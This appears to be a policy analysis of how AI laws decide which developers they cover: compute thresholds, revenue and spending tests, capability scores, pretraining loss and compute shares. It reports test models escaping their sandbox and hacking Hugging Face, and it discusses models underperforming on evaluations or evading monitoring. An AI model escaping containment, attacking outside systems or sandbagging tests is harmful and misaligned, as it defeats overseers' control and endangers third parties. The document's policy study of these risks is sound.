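None of the Chinese models released so far is a good test of strict controls, because their developers could legally rent advanced chips in large numbers until November 2026. Models that begin training after the February 2027 deadline will be a better test. If they still trail by about seven months, either the chip shortage matters less than US officials hope or smugglers are supplying many chips. If the gap widens to a year or two, the earlier controls probably failed mainly because of rental. Sales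 of the H200 will make either result harder to interpret, since each approved shipment gives Chinese developers more of the compute that the rental rule is meant to deny them.

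## Revising the threshold and adding other tests

More efficient training, borrowed models and rented chips all change which developers a fixed threshold covers, so someone has to be able to revise it. The European Commission can do this itself, but in California a state department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass another law to make them.

### How the number can change

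The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that doesn't require reopening the Act. The European Parliament or the Council of member states can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. Under the Act, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, so it may need to change if, for example, algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

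Those reasons support opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the aim is to cover only the leaders, more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can then cross it. Another reason to raise it is that the largest training runs are now far above 10^25. At 10^26, however, the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply to the frontier Claude models that Anthropic trained with less compute than that, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one to keep them covered.

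The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its independent scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months or more after the designation. Designating models individually works well for one unusual model, such as a very efficient one from a small company, but it would work badly for dozens, because officials have to collect evidence on each one and most of that evidence exists only after training.

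California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first report on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a deadline every January until 2039 and gives no end date. A California law normally takes effect on the January 1 after the governor signs it, so a change that the department recommends in January 2027 would usually apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold to twentyfold a year, a threshold that was right when the department wrote its report would be six to twenty times too high by the time it took effect. The legislature can make a change apply sooner, but only with a two-thirds vote.

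When SB 53 passed, the expected problem was instead that the threshold would cover too many models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned of "scope creep", in which cheaper computing pushes more models over the threshold and the law covers developers it was not aimed at. According to the California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill covered some models below the threshold, and legislators deliberately removed them as one of several changes meant to reduce opposition.

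### California's review of November 2026

Governor Newsom's administration didn't wait for the department. On November 18, 2026, it published a separate review by the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations:

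- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which now write their own safety frameworks.
- Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

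The 10^26 threshold isn't in the summary. If the legislature set standards for literally "all" AI companies, it wouldn't need a threshold, but a state is unlikely to require continuous outside testing of every company that trains a small model. The announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful" models, so someone will have to define "powerful", and training compute is the obvious candidate for the measure. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, which leaves that decision to the legislature and his successor.

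The governor's office justified the review by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. The best-known incident began in late July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require anyone to report the hack, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

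Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has blamed reliance on the 10^26 FLOP compute threshold alone for leaving the incident outside the rules. That may be part of the explanation, but probably not the main part. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which seems to refer to the seriousness of the incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that injures nobody would fall outside that category even if the model had taken 10^28 FLOP to train. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

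OpenAI's request to California is consistent with this reading. It asked the state to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to define such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. But SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so his preference for it is not an argument about where to set the threshold.

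A lower threshold would therefore cover more models but might not produce more incident reports. To learn about the next escape, California would also have to change what counts as an incident.

### Anthropic's 10^25 and Sacks's reply

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover a developer if its models require more than 10^25 FLOP and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

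Covered developers would have to do much more than SB 53 requires. They would test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report every six months, maintain a security programme, and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. Anthropic also wants governments to have a way to block or deter the deployment of unsafe models, and lists several options without choosing one.

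David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objects to the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On October 17, he asked on X whether that was still the frontier and warned that a bill he described as written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He repeated the argument on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold, and reports his view that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

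10^27 FLOP is a believable figure for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's highest estimate in mid-2025 was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and fivefold growth a year would have taken the record well past 10^27 by now. But a law about dangerous models has to cover the strongest models, which are not always the ones trained with the most compute. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so they exceeded 10^25 by less than a factor of ten. A threshold near Sacks's frontier figure of 10^27 would miss them.

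So Anthropic has the stronger argument about the number itself. The effect on startups depends on the company-size test. A startup with a good funding round can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. It would need risk reports and an outside evaluator if there were no size test, but the test exempts it from any duties until it earns $500 million from AI or spends $1 billion on research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as covered companies.

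Sacks has a point when he says "eventually". Training gets cheaper every year, so in time the compute condition will exclude almost no one, and the money conditions will determine which companies are covered. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation but not for growth in the AI industry, so more companies will exceed it if AI sales keep growing. Those companies will be large by any ordinary standard, so "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. Still, a company with $600 million in revenue would have to produce the same reports as one with $50 billion.

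The phrase "requiring more than" 10^25 FLOP also leaves unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute used to train the original. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue might fine-tune a large open-weight model with very little compute of its own. If the original training counts, the rule could cover many companies that only build products on other people's models, which would make Sacks's prediction more plausible. A bill based on Anthropic's framework could avoid this by counting only the developer's own compute, as SB 53 does, but it would then exempt every fine-tuner.

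### Four questions for any test

California's checklist includes how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Once money is at stake, it also matters how easily a developer can stay outside the rule without weakening its models.

| Test | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
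| Training compute | Yes | Mostly, apart from synthetic data and later stages | With the developer's or cloud provider's records | Fairly, though borrowing from other models avoids it |
| Company revenue | Yes, if the rule uses last year's | Yes, unless only AI revenue counts | Yes, for listed companies | Fairly, if affiliates count |
| Research spending | Yes, from the budget | Needs a definition of AI research | Through audited accounts | Fairly, if affiliates count |
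| Measured capability | No | No agreed test exists | With access to the model | No, because a model can underperform |
| Pretraining loss | Developers can forecast it | Needs a shared test text | Only with the model as it was after pretraining | Not without technical auditors |
| Share of compute spent on research | Yes, the company plans it | No, somebody must classify every job | With the company's internal logs | Not without auditors |

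### Testing the company

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists the choice of companies among the early design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should target large AI companies, identified by a characteristic such as their research spending, instead of individual models.

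Regulating companies based on their AI research spending has a big advantage when methods improve quickly, because a company that spends billions remains covered when it learns to train a frontier model with a tenth of the compute. Its duties can also apply to all its models, including internal and small ones, so nobody has to decide whether synthetic data pushed a particular model over a compute threshold.

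Spending is a better test than revenue for a laboratory funded by investors rather than sales. SB 53 leaves such a laboratory in its lighter tier, and a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives would exempt it entirely. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that even the lower of the bill's two tiers requires more than $50 million in revenue. Anthropic's alternative condition, $1 billion in research spending, would cover the laboratory once it spent that much, even if it had sold nothing.

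A new laboratory with very good methods could still get close to the recent frontier while spending less than $1 billion a year, and so before it had any duties. If a laboratory with no revenue spent $950 million a year on research compute, and 9.6 percent of that went on final training runs, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, it would spend $91 million on those runs. That is enough for a run of between 1.6 × 10^25 and 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper figure is about what one outside observer now guesses that Anthropic used for its Opus 4 series.

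A test based on spending alone would also cover too many companies, including those that spend billions on self-driving cars or video recommendations. Anthropic's compute condition excludes most of them, and this may be the most useful function of a low compute threshold in a combined test.

### Measuring capability

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, which is what lawmakers care about. Anthropic says in its framework that introducing one may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the government learn to measure capabilities now, using a combined score such as Epoch AI's capabilities index. It also recommends including some private tests so that companies can't train for them.

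A capability test needs a finished model, so it can't trigger a duty to notify the authorities before training or to protect the model from theft during training. The timing is much less of a problem for duties that begin at release, since a developer of a strong model will test it anyway.

Gaming of the tests is harder to deal with. A developer could train a model to do badly on the relevant questions, or test it without the tools its customers will use. An evaluator can briefly train a copy of the model to bring out hidden skills, but this requires deep access to the model.

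Separate tests for biology, hacking and loss of control would fit the risks better than a combined score. But they would require several cutoffs instead of one, and competent evaluators may disagree about each.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure on November 22, 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. For each token of a test text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss and the perplexity are then

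loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Pachocki's limits would cap progress, but a regulator could also use the same measurements to decide which developers a law covers.

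A coverage test based on loss would fix the main weakness of a compute threshold, because it would still cover a developer whose efficient methods reach a low loss with less compute. Developers can also forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones. Kaplan, whose research helped establish those forecasts, calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three reasons why it would make a poor limit on its own.

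One problem with a cap on loss is that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the scores on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same comparison with o3, which scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a cap on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

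Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text with a Z, though it may be extremely capable.

A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion. The loss on each would be −ln(10^−9), or 20.7, which adds about 0.02 to the average loss. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. If OpenAI's figures are also averages per token, the change would hide nearly a year of progress at that rate. At the rate since February 2026, 0.156 a year, it would hide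 about seven weeks.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch the crude tricks by reading the training code and data. They are less sure auditors could catch changes with an innocent explanation, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once or dividing text into tokens differently. Pachocki acknowledges that comparing laboratories is difficult, and OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, which other companies don't have. Larsen and colleagues expect a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test text.

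Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This objection is serious for a cap but matters much less for a coverage test, because a developer with safety duties has less reason to change its training method than one that can't train a better base model.

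A cap on loss might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stays the same, the scores of open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's index still rise 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave similarly, a cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. It would probably achieve less, since companies would move researchers and chips to work the cap didn't restrict.

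Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies under a cap would keep finding better pretraining methods without using them. Somebody could steal these methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the cap ended. They still support the proposal as a first standard that others could add to, provided a reasonable third party decides disputes. Kaplan would track, alongside loss, the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

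The practical difficulty in deciding coverage this way is getting the right version of the model. Reinforcement learning changes how a model predicts ordinary text, so an inspector needs the version that the developer saved after pretraining, which companies seldom publish. A regulator with that much access could ask for the training logs and test results instead.

### Shares of compute

Another option is to limit how a company divides its compute. Lifland and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company use at least 70 percent to serve outside users and at least 25 percent for safety research. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent, so that auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety work. Publication would also discourage the company from disguising research on stronger models as safety research.

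Those shares leave 5 percent for everything else. Five percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 is about $500 million, enough for one to four training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The rule would greatly slow a company's research, but it wouldn't keep any single model below a training threshold.

Regulators also can't use the share of compute that goes to research to decide which companies to regulate. A startup with 500 chips and no customers may use all its compute for research, while Google uses a far smaller share of a much larger total. A rule based on this share first needs another test to determine which companies it covers. Company spending is the natural choice, since the auditors will be working inside the company anyway.

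### Three invented developers

Three developers with different kinds of model illustrate how much the tests' results differ. A large American laboratory has very efficient methods and has used no more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train any of its own models. A foreign company has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and published its parameters. An American startup has downloaded that model and fine-tuned it for security work. The capability scores use the same scale as Anthropic's index, with a cutoff of 150, just above o3's score.

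| | Large laboratory | Startup | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| AI revenue | $8 billion | $30 million | $250 million |
| AI research spending | $12 billion | $40 million | $800 million |
| Capability score | 170 | 161 | 160 |
| **Covered by:** | | | |
| Compute above 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
| Compute above 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
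| Compute above 10^26, and revenue above $500 million | No | No | No |
| Compute above 10^25, and either revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Capability score above 150 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California, New York and Illinois impose their heavier duties only on companies that use more than 10^26 operations of training compute and have more than $500 million in revenue. None of the three companies meets both conditions. The company with the strongest model has enough revenue but used too little training compute, and the only company above the compute threshold has too little revenue. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would cover the company with the strongest model, which is the best argument for Anthropic's proposal.

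Only the capability test covers the startup. Its fine-tuning cost roughly $240,000 to $1.1 million and used about 0.2 percent of the original compute, far below every compute threshold, including Europe's one-third test for modified models. It is less clear whether the startup should be regulated, since nearly all of its model's ability came from the foreign developer. Every other company that downloads the same model would also score around 160, so a capability test that didn't exempt them would burden far more startups than Anthropic's 10^25 threshold would. A fairer rule would depend on whether the startup has added a dangerous skill or removed a safeguard, which would require testing the model before and after the change.

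Either compute threshold alone covers the foreign developer on paper, but this may have little practical effect. The state can do little to a company that ignores the law if the company has no office or customers in California. Officials may also not know how much compute it used for training, because they can count the parameters in the published files but not the training tokens. A private foreign company's accounts are no easier to see.

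The model's capability is the only figure in the table that a regulator could establish without the company's help, because anyone can download the model and test it. The developer also can't easily hide a skill, because evaluators can retrain their copy to reveal it. These tests come too late to prevent the release, but the regulator could still warn the people who defend against the attacks the model makes easier, and impose duties on the cloud companies that offer it to American customers.
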